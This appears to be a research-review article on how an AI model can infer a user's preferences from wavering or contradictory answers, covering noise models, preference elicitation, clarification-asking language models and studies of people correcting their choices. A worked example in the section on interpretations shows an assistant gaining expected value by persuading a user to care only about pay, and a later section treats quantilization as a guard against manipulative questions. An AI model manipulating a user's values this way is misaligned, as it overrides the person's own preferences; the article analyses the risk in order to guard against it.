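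The researchers then ran simulations with four options, 50 rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1. One simulated learner usually picked the option with the best record and occasionally tried one at random. A robot with the right model of this learner raised her total by 2.1 points, while a robot that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 4.0. For four of the five kinds of learner, a robot that made this assumption was worse than no robot.

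Chan and colleagues simulated a person who repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure. On her own, she never stops making mistakes. But the robot can infer exactly how the last round went from whether she switches. Surprisingly, with the robot's help she lost 3.5 points to bad choices, close to the 3.2 that the best unaided player lost. Inconsistent answers can therefore be very informative if the system knows what makes them change. It usually won't know, and the study tested only simulated people. Some of the robots did harm when they had the wrong model of how a person learns.

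This game is close to Kosoy's suggestion of modelling the user as a learning algorithm with some internal source of information, but the source is different. Chan and colleagues' player learns from payoffs she sees, whereas someone who donates to prevent malaria abroad may never see the result and has to learn by reflecting.

In a toy model of reflection, each day's thinking gives the user a noisy impression of how the two jobs compare. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and she answers according to the average of her impressions so far. If a single day's impression is right 69% of the time, her answer is right 84% of the time after four days and 93% after nine. Under a model of pure noise, her ninth answer is no more likely to be right than her first.

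The order of the answers therefore matters. Three answers for the money followed by seven for the evenings suggest that she was learning what she prefers, while the same ten answers in mixed order look more like noise. A system that recorded only that 70% favored the evenings would lose this information. If she is still learning, experience would also help, so the assistant might propose that she stay late at her current office for a few evenings before Friday.

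### Preferences made by the question

Perhaps she has no preference until the question prompts her to form one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this possibility, including work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In their best-known experiments, people tended to choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a larger one. When asked to price the bets, many of the same people put the higher price on the bet they had turned down.

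No pair of fixed values explains both answers, even allowing for noise. The user could show the same pattern. She might choose the description of her week that has free evenings over one that doesn't. But if the assistant asks how many pounds would make up for losing those evenings, she might name a sum that the new job easily covers, perhaps because a question about pounds makes her give money more weight. The assistant would then have two stable but incompatible measurements of how much she values free evenings relative to money.

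Answering a question can also change the user's later answers. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Suppose the user starts with no preference, and each answer moves the gap by 0.5 towards the option she picked. If she happens to pick the evenings first, the probability that she picks them again is 62%, and it rises to 73% after a second such answer. She will seem to be discovering that she loves her evenings, but she would have seemed to discover the opposite if her first answer had gone the other way.

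Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should worry less about satisfying fixed preferences and more about how AI systems shape preferences over time. They want the changes to be ones the person endorses on reflection. This standard is attractive, but the assistant would have to ask the person whether she endorses a change, and a preference created by the assistant's questions could affect her answer to that too.

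The table below sets out what a 70% record would mean under each model and a sign that might distinguish it from the others.

| Source of the wavering | What 70% for the evenings would mean | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A gap of 0.85 | Close calls waver, easy ones don't, and the date makes no difference |
| Coin flips on 40% of occasions | A gap of 1.61 | Mistakes on easy questions too |
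| Costly thinking, with a 60–40 lean | A gap of 0.44 | Answers slide towards the lean when she is tired |
| A false belief | Unclear until she has the facts | Correcting the belief changes the answer |
| Impatience | Unclear until the delays are equal | Moving both options into the future changes the answer |
| Learning | Little by itself, since recent answers count for more | Answers settle after reflection or experience |
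| Construction during questioning | No value that existed beforehand | Choosing and pricing give different results |

The signs are far from conclusive. A user may be tired, impatient and still learning all at once, and her answers can settle because she has learned something or because the questions have influenced her. Researchers could separate those two causes in a large group by giving half the people a different first question. An assistant can't make this comparison because it has only one user and can't start her again from the beginning.

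### Behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

One might hope that a clever enough system could learn the right model from the data, along with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it can't do so without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. If π is her behaviour in every possible situation, a pair fits her when

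p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the behaviour. So even if the assistant knew how the user would act in every situation, it could still describe her in any of these ways:

- She values her evenings, and paying the rent distorts her Monday answers.
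- She is perfectly rational and values whatever she picks at the time, which is money on Mondays and evenings on Saturdays.
- She values nothing, and her answers are habits.
- She hates her evenings and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any program that fits the user must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The second and third descriptions need only a few lines beyond that, so they are about as simple as a description can be. The fourth is as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner.

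The first description is the sensible one, but it probably needs a longer program because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd descriptions are simple if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue informally that the sensible description is much longer, and label this claim a conjecture.

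A wrong choice can have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, if we know nothing about the reward function, for any policy there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

Armstrong retells the result for a wider audience in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, where a commenter thought it less alarming than it sounds. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, although he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this one observation is enough to discard the idea that he always does the opposite of what he wants, and that more observations like it would discard most of the harmful alternatives. Armstrong replied that each such test removes some reward functions but leaves a great many others, and that adding enough tests amounts to writing the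 person's values in by hand. They didn't settle how many tests would be enough.

The commenter's example works only because everyone already assumes that he didn't want to be stabbed. A system that made a few hundred assumptions as safe as that one might avoid the worst errors. But such assumptions are hardest to find for close calls. Sensible people could disagree, for example, about whether the user's worry on rent day is a bias or a sound reason.

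The argument can also look too strong, because a similar one applies to physics. One could presumably move information between physical laws and starting conditions without changing any prediction. Physicists can tolerate that because they mostly want the predictions. An AI system, however, would use the reward function to act in ways the person never would, and in those cases the four descriptions of the user lead to very different actions.

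### What asking adds

In Dialogic RL, the AI can ask the user questions, so it doesn't rely on watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann's own poker example suggests why this should help. A player with a strong hand decides to call instead of folding. She may want the money and think her cards are probably the best. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she is attracted to him, and his confident manner makes her think he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but one question about who she thinks is winning would distinguish them.

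But it would do so only if she answers truthfully. Her words are also behaviour, so the proof covers them too. Someone who always does the opposite of what she wants could also say the opposite of what she believes. The essay *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on a database of statements labelled as true or misleading, and points out that the labels are also human answers. The labels could therefore be misleading too.

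Questions therefore help only when combined with what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about a person's values or rationality that no observation can establish. Dialogic RL contains several. The AI takes an answer as evidence of the user's knowledge state once she has accepted the annotation, and it believes later answers over earlier ones. These assumptions seem more reasonable than assuming that everything a person does is nearly optimal, and they are easier to inspect because a critic can read them and object to any one of them.

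Questions can also reveal how people distinguish a bias from a value. *Normative assumptions* compares a buyer who offers more money after hearing a large random number, after receiving a compliment from the seller, and after receiving that compliment in front of an audience. Most people would call the first a bias and the last perfectly reasonable, although the buyer does the same thing in both cases. The essay describes rationality as mainly a theory "about what shouldn't matter".

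The same is true of a standard test of irrationality. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the item she started with and less money. One reader of the essay noted that she might enjoy the swapping and be paying for that. An observer can't rule this out from her trades alone, but she could tell someone who asked.

So the assistant could ask the user whether having just paid the rent should affect how much she would give up for her evenings. She might say that it shouldn't, because the rent comes every month and she has budgeted for it. Or she might say that it should, because rent day is the only time she sees her finances clearly. This reply could waver too, but it would be direct evidence about which of her answers to trust, which repeating the original question ten more times wouldn't provide.

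### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Developers could also keep the model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a simple delivery game in which players steer a vehicle to a goal and score points. Participants learned the scoring, then watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. The researchers compared judging a route by the points it earned with judging it by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones, which they call regret. The two methods can disagree when a meandering route picks up a coin.

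Showing participants the relevant totals, in groups of about 40, made their answers fit the chosen model significantly better. Training them to do the calculation also improved the fit, though with only ten people per group. Rewording the question had a weaker effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers slightly towards adding up points, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on how well answers fitted the regret model.

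The training in adding up points carried over to a second game with different graphics and scoring, but the training in regret did not, possibly because calculating regret tired people out. In the original game, answers from people trained to add up points fit the model better than answers from untrained people but were worse data for the system to learn from, so a closer fit to the model doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the reward.

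Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could keep the two apart because they had set the scoring themselves, but nobody can do that for a user's own life. If she has no settled view about evenings and money, training her to judge each option by its immediate outcomes could give her one. Her answers would then fit the model perfectly, and the assistant would lose its best evidence that the model was wrong.

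Explaining the question, as in Kosoy's annotations, is safer than training the answer, because an explanation can remove a misunderstanding without suggesting how much the evenings should count.

### When any interpretation will do

Kosoy replied that when a user has incoherent beliefs, the AI can learn any of the equally plausible interpretations. Whether this is harmless depends on what the interpretations recommend. An example is the three gaps that fitted the user's 70% record, with the shorter commute as the only other consideration.

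| Gap in favour of the evenings | Net value of staying if the commute is worth 0.3 | Net value of staying if the commute is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | +0.14 | −0.76 |
| 0.85 | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| 1.61 | +1.31 | +0.41 |

If the commute is worth 0.3, she should stay whichever gap is right, so the assistant can use any of them without asking more questions. If it is worth 1.2, whether she should stay depends on which gap is right. An assistant that picked the largest gap would turn the job down, leaving her 0.76 worse off if the smallest were correct.

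The assistant can consider every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Evans and colleagues keep a probability for each, and an AI could check how each action would turn out under all of them. Here, taking the job would leave her at most 0.41 worse off and staying would leave her up to 0.76 worse off, so a cautious assistant with no idea which gap was right would lean towards the job. It would do better to find out whether she had been paying attention, because the disagreement depends on that.

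Kosoy's reply covers only equally plausible interpretations, and nobody finds it plausible that users hate whatever they pick. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that neither the data nor a preference for simplicity will rule it out. Kosoy's AI would need built-in assumptions about people to do that, so her reply depends on how good those assumptions are.

An AI with a free choice of interpretation might also favour one that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how this could lead it to change the person. Suppose the assistant gives a 5% probability to the idea that whatever the user wants after some heavy persuasion is what she truly values. Leaving her alone is worth 6 either way. Persuading her to care only about pay is worth 10 if that idea is right, because pay is easy to deliver, and 5.9 if it is wrong. The expected value of persuading her is

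0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5.9 ≈ 6.1

which is slightly better than leaving her alone. The assistant would manipulate her on the strength of an interpretation that it thinks is almost certainly false. Kosoy's limit on how hard the AI optimises its questions would make such persuasion less likely. The AI's model of the user also has to treat answers that follow manipulation as corrupted, so that it never counts them as her values.

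## Deciding what to ask, and what to do when the user cannot answer

The assistant has time for perhaps three or four more questions before Friday, so it must choose them carefully. Preference elicitation is the design of questions that reveal what someone prefers. Its main methods differ in how they choose the next question, and even more in how they handle wrong or missing answers.

### Measuring values with gambles

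The standard gamble builds on work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It turns a person's choices under risk into numbers:

1. Pick the best and worst outcomes under discussion and give them the values 1 and 0. For the user, the best might be the higher salary with every evening free, and the worst her current salary with no free evenings.
2. Ask whether she would rather keep her current job for certain or take a gamble that has a probability p of the best outcome and otherwise gives her the worst.
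3. Raise p if she prefers the certain job, and lower it if she prefers the gamble.
4. Stop when she can't choose between them. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so her current job is worth p too.

If the assistant halves the remaining range each time, four answers narrow it to a sixteenth of the scale. But this search cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose her job is really worth 0.8 and she mistakenly accepts a gamble with p = 0.5 on the first question. The assistant then searches only below 0.5, and it will settle just under 0.5 even if she answers every later question correctly. Declining to answer does less damage, because the assistant can stop and keep the range it has.

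The method also leads to the questions people answer worst, because each step brings the two options closer in value, and participants in the kidney studies wavered most on close calls. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use an easier version that asks only whether a value lies above or below some level. They point out that a system can often find an optimal or nearly optimal decision while knowing very little about a person's values.

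### Asking only when the answer could change the decision

Bayesian elicitation assigns a probability to each set of values the user might have and updates the probabilities after every answer. It scores a question by its expected value of information (EVOI), which is how much better the assistant expects its decision to be once it has the answer. Let b be the assistant's current beliefs, b_y its beliefs after answer y, and V(b) the expected value of the best option under b. Then

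EVOI = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose the new job (option A) is worth 1 to the user if money matters more to her and 0 if her evenings do, and the assistant thinks these equally likely. Her current job (option B) is worth 0.6 either way. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should choose B, since A has an expected value of only 0.5. If it asks which matters more and she always answers correctly, it will choose A half the time and B half the time, for an average value of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than it would get without asking.

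If she is right only 86% of the time, A is worth 0.86 when she says "money", and the average falls to 0.73. The table shows how quickly the question loses value as her answers become less accurate.

| Chance that her answer is right | Average value after asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 86% | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 50–60% | 0.60 | 0 |

At 60%, an answer in favour of money makes A worth 0.6, which is no better than B. Her answer would still tell the assistant something about her, but no answer would change what it does, so it shouldn't ask. The percentages come from the assistant's assumed model of her mistakes.

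A Bayesian system can treat a refusal as one more possible answer. If the user declines a quarter of the time for reasons unrelated to her preferences, and otherwise answers perfectly, the question is worth 0.15 instead of 0.20. The question is worth 0.18 if she instead declines 40% of the time when her evenings matter more, perhaps because she feels she ought to want the money, and 10% of the time when money matters more. She still declines a quarter of the time overall, but a refusal now lowers the probability that money matters more to 20%. The system can use this information only if it knows how often she declines in each case, which it won't know for a new user.

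Most systems plan only one question ahead, because planning a whole sequence takes far more computation. This can make them stop too early with a user who wavers. Suppose she has told the assistant once, with 86% reliability, that money matters more, and each further question carries a penalty of 0.03 for the time and patience it takes. Repeating the question on another day would improve the decision by only 0.024, so a system that plans one question ahead stops asking and chooses the new job.

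But there is a 24% chance she would contradict herself, which would put the assistant back at even odds. A third question would then be worth 0.13, or 0.10 after subtracting the penalty for asking it. Counting that possibility doubles the second question's value to 0.048, which makes it worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that a question of little value in itself can be useful because its answer makes a later question worthwhile.

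*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* shows that, when only one question will be asked, asking someone to pick the best of k options does at least as well as any other question with k possible answers. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that the best shortlist to ask about is also the best shortlist to recommend, and gets similar results under two models of user error. The assistant could therefore show the user two working arrangements and ask which she would take, instead of asking an abstract question about money and time.

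That advice holds only if she can pick from a shortlist as reliably as she can answer other questions, but she chooses differently on Monday and Saturday. If she can say with near certainty whether she would miss putting the children to bed, asking her that may be more useful than asking for a direct choice, which she gets right 70% of the time.

### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian system needs a starting probability for every set of values the user might have, and with a new user these may be little better than guesses. Boutilier, Patrascu and their co-authors do without them. Their system keeps a set U of all the value functions that fit the user's answers so far, and it looks at how badly each option could turn out. The maximum regret of option x is

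MR(x) = max over u in U of [u(best option under u) − u(x)]

The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning its regret in the worst case. Kosoy's subjective regret instead weights outcomes by the user's own beliefs.

In the job example, suppose the assistant knows only that A is worth something between 0 and 1. If it picks B, the user could lose at most 0.4, which happens if A is worth 1. If it picks A, she could lose 0.6, which happens if A is worth 0. So it picks B, as before. Asking whether A is worth more than 0.5 reduces the maximum regret from 0.4 to 0.1. If she says yes, the assistant switches to A, with a maximum regret of 0.1. If she says no, it keeps B, with no regret.

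Boutilier and colleagues compared ways of choosing such questions. One strategy is to ask about whichever value the system has estimated least precisely. This has the best theoretical guarantee, but asking only about values relevant to the leading options worked much better in experiments. Even if an assistant has no idea how the user feels about the new office's canteen, it doesn't need to ask if the answer couldn't change the decision.

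A refusal to answer does little harm here, because the set of possible values stays the same and the assistant can still recommend B and tell the user the most she could lose by choosing it.

Wrong or inconsistent answers are far more serious for basic minimax regret than missing ones, because each answer permanently rules out some values. Say A is really worth 1, but on a bad day the user tells the assistant that it is worth less than 0.5. The assistant picks B and calculates that she can't lose anything, but she loses 0.4. If she later says that A is worth more than 0.5, no value fits both answers and the method can't recommend anything. A designer could reduce the problem by letting an answer of "less than 0.5" rule out only values well above 0.5, but that would weaken the guarantee.

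### Language models that choose their own questions

Until recently, a programmer had to list the possible values and questions in advance. Language models can now generate both. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, assigns probabilities to what the user might want, and predicts how the user would reply in each case. It then asks the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI) after subtracting a penalty for the user's effort, and acts once no question's EVOI exceeds its penalty.

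The EVOI method was tested on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. The EVOI method, without tuning, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

*CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. This can waste questions on things that don't affect the decision. For example, asking the user whether she would save or spend the extra pay might resolve a complete unknown without helping her choose between the jobs.

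*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its system, REVOIR, asks what the person meant before answering an ambiguous question. On a small language model, the version that chose questions to gain information asked up to nine per conversation and never scored above 0.54 out of 1 for correctness. The version that chose them by value of information reached 0.55 with fewer than six. The gain in correctness is slight, so the main benefit is fewer questions.

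REVOIR also takes into account that the user can correct a mistake afterwards, so it asks fewer questions when corrections are easy. In a simulated kitchen where the assistant had to cook to someone's hidden tastes, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In the same study, ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when given more time to think, apparently because they used the extra time to polish an answer to their first interpretation.

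All these users were language models. Nine people checked a sample of conversations, half from REVOIR and half from a rival system. They agreed with the simulated user's verdict on the final answer in 72 of 89 cases, mostly ones where the simulated user was satisfied. Of the 18 answers the simulated users rejected, people would have rejected only eight. The simulated users also started with a definite intention, so the results don't show how well REVOIR would work for someone who hasn't formed one yet.

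People react to questions in ways these calculations leave out. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or arranging a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke a requirement the person had been given, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

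People who had answered questions were more satisfied than those who had not, but they accepted more of the flawed recommendations unchanged (52% compared with 39%) and spent less time reviewing each recommendation (an average of 55 seconds compared with 81). They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the flaw was in a part of the plan the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

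Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations took people's answers into account, and people also accepted more of the sound recommendations. But a system like REVOIR relies on users to correct its mistakes. If asking questions makes users less likely to notice a mistake, the EVOI formula overstates the value of a question. An assistant that has asked a user about her evenings should probably ask her to check its plan for those evenings especially carefully.

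### Kosoy's query game

These systems treat a bad question as a waste of the user's time. In the opening problem that Kosoy set for Dialogic RL, an "ugly" question ends the game with zero reward. Formally, the AI has a set of actions A, a set of queries Q and a set of annotations N. A possible world specifies the reward for each action and whether each pairing of a query with an annotation is good, bad (the user can't answer) or ugly:

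W = [0, 1]^A × {good, bad, ugly}^(Q × N)

The label "good" or "bad" applies to a query and its explanation together, so the same query can be bad with one explanation and good with another. Each query represents a quantity that depends on the world, such as the reward for an action. A hypothesis is a probability distribution over worlds. One hypothesis, h*, describes what the user believes, but the AI starts with only a probability that each candidate is h*.

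A good query returns the average, under h*, of the quantity it asks about. Using few queries, the AI should do nearly as well, on average and judged by the user's beliefs, as an AI that knew h* from the start.

Kosoy suggested starting with the simplest nontrivial version and with bounds that depend on the sizes of the sets. Nobody appears to have published a bound for this game, or a limit that no algorithm can beat.

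If every query is good and the AI can ask for the expected reward of each action, it needs one query per action to find the best one. If no query is good, it can do no better than the action that looks best at the start. Between these extremes, the risk grows quickly with the number of queries. With ten actions and an independent 5% chance that any given query is ugly, the AI has only a 60% chance of asking about all ten without an ugly query. Unless the best action is far better than its first guess, it should ask much less.

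The job example roughly illustrates the trade-off. A perfect answer raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, so the question is worth asking if the chance of losing everything by asking is below 25%. The game doesn't allow for unreliable answers, but if the answer were only 86% reliable, the limit would drop to about 18%. A useful theorem would have to show how an AI can learn which kinds of query are safe without making too many dangerous ones while learning.

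### When the user declines to answer

The simpler of Kosoy's two treatments of refusals assumes that the questions the user can answer provide enough information to make the decision. The user with the job offer may be unable to say how many pounds an evening is worth, but if she can say which of several imaginary weeks she would prefer, her choices may be enough to decide whether she should take the job. This assumption is plausible for many decisions, but it isn't guaranteed to hold when the options are close in value.

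Her other treatment lowers the standard by comparing the AI with an agent that knows only the answers the user could give. If she can't answer anything about money and evenings, that agent would also choose B. An AI that chose B would then have zero regret, even though knowing her mind fully would have gained it another 0.2 on average.

The AI still has to ask good questions under the lower standard, because the reference agent has every answer the AI could have obtained, whether or not the AI asked for it. Before the questioning starts, somebody has to decide which answers count as obtainable. Otherwise, an AI could improve its score by tiring the user out until she stopped replying.

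Pressing the user for an answer can be worse than letting her decline to answer. If she has no idea and flips a coin to satisfy the assistant, her answer is right half the time. If the assistant treats that answer as 86% reliable, it will choose the new job whenever the coin lands on money. The average value is then 0.55, compared with 0.60 if it hadn't asked. So the assistant should always offer "I don't know" as a reply and shouldn't treat it as a failure.

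Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar case by having their simulated user answer a fifth of requests for clarification with "Not sure, whatever you think is right" or something similar. REVOIR was given no advance information about these replies but still gave the most correct answers in most of the comparisons. When they raised the share of such replies in steps up to 90%, REVOIR and its information-seeking variant continued to perform well, while systems that keep no explicit record of what the user might mean got noticeably worse.

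Those refusals came at random, whereas a real person is most likely to say "I don't know" about the trade-offs she finds hardest, which are often the ones the decision depends on. Her reason for declining also affects what the assistant should do next. If the question confused her, it needs a better annotation. If she can't put a number on something, a comparison may be easier. Viappiani and Boutilier use only comparisons, partly because people find it hard to state their values precisely. If she would rather not discuss her children with an AI, the assistant should drop the subject and work with what it already knows.

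### Keeping questions from manipulating the user

An AI that searches hard for the highest-scoring question may find one that scores well because of how it affects the person. Kosoy guards against this with quantilization, in which the AI starts from a broad distribution of fairly ordinary questions, ranks them by usefulness, and picks at random from the top fraction.

If a share m of the ordinary questions are manipulative and the AI samples from the top fraction f, the chance that it asks a manipulative one is at most

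m / f

Suppose one possible question in 10,000 would manipulate the user, and the AI picks at random from the top-ranked tenth. Even if the manipulative questions all rank at the very top, the AI will ask one at most once in 1,000 questions, whereas an AI that always asked the top question would ask one every time. REVOIR drafts five questions and asks the best, which has a similar effect, though this method was chosen for performance. At the same rate of manipulative questions, it would ask one at most once in 2,000 times.

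Quantilization assumes that useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones. If useful questions were as rare as manipulative ones, the AI would have to narrow f until the bound gave no protection. The assumption seems reasonable for extreme manipulation, since people routinely ask each other helpful questions without brainwashing anyone. But small risks add up, and forty questions that each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk carry a total risk of about 4%. Kosoy expects the AI to learn over time to recognize manipulation and steer further away from it. She would also have the AI write a case against each annotation for the user to read, to guard against misleading ones.

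Mild nudges are a harder problem because they are common. If a fifth of ordinary questions slightly encourage one answer, as a question about evenings does when it mentions the rent, then the top-scoring tenth could consist entirely of leading questions. They may also score higher than neutral questions, because they tend to get firm, consistent answers, which look like reliable information. Quantilization wouldn't prevent this, so the assistant would need to compare her answers to differently worded versions of a question, leaving fewer questions for other topics.

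### Questions that prompt reflection

If the user hasn't thought about a trade-off, it may be better to ask a question that gets her to think before she judges. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment around this idea, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their main study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a small grid world, where a blue agent gathers apples among three neighbours who each own an orchard.

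The system shows the person a few varied examples, and the person says whether the blue agent acted respectfully and why. A language model then infers which features the person may be relying on and suggests others. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the system, the model infers that the person may care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests considering whether the agent helps pick up rubbish or steals apples. The person replies and can revise earlier explanations. Finally, the system presents the cases where its predictions are least certain for the person to judge, and uses the whole conversation to classify new cases.

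Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The system's balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, was 68% on held-out scenarios, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue, so the dialogue seems to have helped. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without. That result is less certain because the group was so small. Simple neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person did better, reaching 79%. Reflection helps most when a person can give only a few examples and their views differ from other people's.

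Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a success, since reflection is supposed to refine people's views. But the suggestions may also have created some of the views the system then learned. Participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so a suggestion that shaped someone's labels would also make the system look more accurate. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study and one of the nine in the second revised their explanations, which suggests that most didn't change their minds drastically.

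A follow-up study could randomly assign people different suggestions and have them label the scenarios again a month later. If their labels shifted with the suggestions they saw, the system would be creating part of what it measured. An assistant with one user can't run that experiment, but it can ask for her reasons in her own words before suggesting any, and keep her answer to compare with what she says later.

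## Showing users their contradictions and asking them to resolve them

An assistant that keeps a record of a user's answers will probably find some that can't all be right. Kosoy proposes that the AI explain the contradiction and ask the user to settle it. This helps only if the user can see why her answers conflict, wants to fix them, and ends up with answers closer to what she values. Economists have tested whether people correct their contradictions, with mixed results, but it is much harder to test whether the corrections are improvements.

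### Finding a contradiction

Suppose the employer adds a halfway post to the offer, so the user now has three options:

| Option | Extra pay per year | Free evenings per week |
|---|---|---|
| A: new job | £8,000 | 1 |
| B: current job | £0 | 5 |
| C: halfway post | £4,000 | 3 |

The assistant asks about one pair at a time. She picks A over B, because £8,000 would make a real difference. She picks B over C, because £4,000 doesn't seem worth two evenings a week. She picks C over A, because another £4,000 doesn't seem worth another two evenings. Each answer makes sense by itself, but if r gives the value of each option, together they require

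r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

The new job would have to be worth more than itself, so no reward function fits all three answers.

A system can find such cycles by recording each answer as an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one and looking for a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. If the user has compared every pair, the system only has to check the options three at a time, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. With ten options, the user compares 45 pairs and the system checks 120 groups of three, which a computer can do almost instantly.

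Other contradictions depend on a rule that the answers don't include. A user who would pay £200 for a free evening but not £100 contradicts herself only if she would rather keep more money than less. Even a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is a contradiction only for someone who thinks her preferences should form a ranking. So the system needs to know which rules the user accepts as well as what she chose.

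The check also misses most mistakes. Suppose she does have a ranking, and each answer has an independent 14% chance of being wrong, roughly the rate for the hardest kidney pairs. At least one of the three answers will be wrong 36% of the time, but the answers will form a cycle only 12% of the time. In most of the other cases she has swapped two neighbouring options, which gives a ranking that is wrong but consistent.

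### Choosing which answer to reverse

The user can break the cycle by reversing any one of her answers.

| Answer she reverses | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | Current job, halfway post, new job |
| B over C | Halfway post, new job, current job |
| C over A | New job, current job, halfway post |

Each repair changes one answer, and each puts a different job first. If she has a true ranking but chooses at random which answer to reverse, she has a one-in-three chance of putting the right job first, the same as if she had picked a job at random.

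The assistant could also resolve the cycle without asking her. It could, for example, fit a Bradley–Terry model to her three answers, but the best fit gives every option the same value. The assistant would then conclude that she doesn't mind which job she has, when she may mind a great deal.

She may also want to do something other than reverse an answer. Perhaps she thought the halfway post included weekend shifts, in which case the assistant needs a better annotation. She might decide that the three options are about equal, or see nothing wrong with the cycle. An assistant that offered her only the three reversals would not learn which of these was true.

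### Endorsing rules and breaking them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied whether people regard their contradictions as mistakes. They first asked 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, which of six standard rules for choosing rationally between lotteries they wanted to follow. For each rule, participants could have the experimenters apply it for them or make the relevant choice themselves. Either decision could determine their pay, so endorsing a bad rule could cost them money.

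The participants then made 33 choices among lotteries worth up to $30. The researchers had picked many of these choices because people in earlier studies had broken the rules on them. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed, and explained it. Participants could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it once they understood the rule and what it implies for their choices.

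People endorsed the rules about 85% of the time, but endorsing a rule didn't make them more likely to follow it. They broke endorsed rules in 30% of tests and rules they hadn't endorsed in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what they did about the 468 violations of endorsed rules. In the few remaining cases, they changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

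| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency: pick the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Stochastic dominance: pick the lottery with the better odds of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
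| Independence: if you pick A over B, still do so when both are mixed equally with C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: ignore a change to an outcome that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Violations of stochastic dominance made up 41% of the total, and people corrected them least often. Weighting every rule equally would raise the overall share of corrected choices from 47% to 57%.

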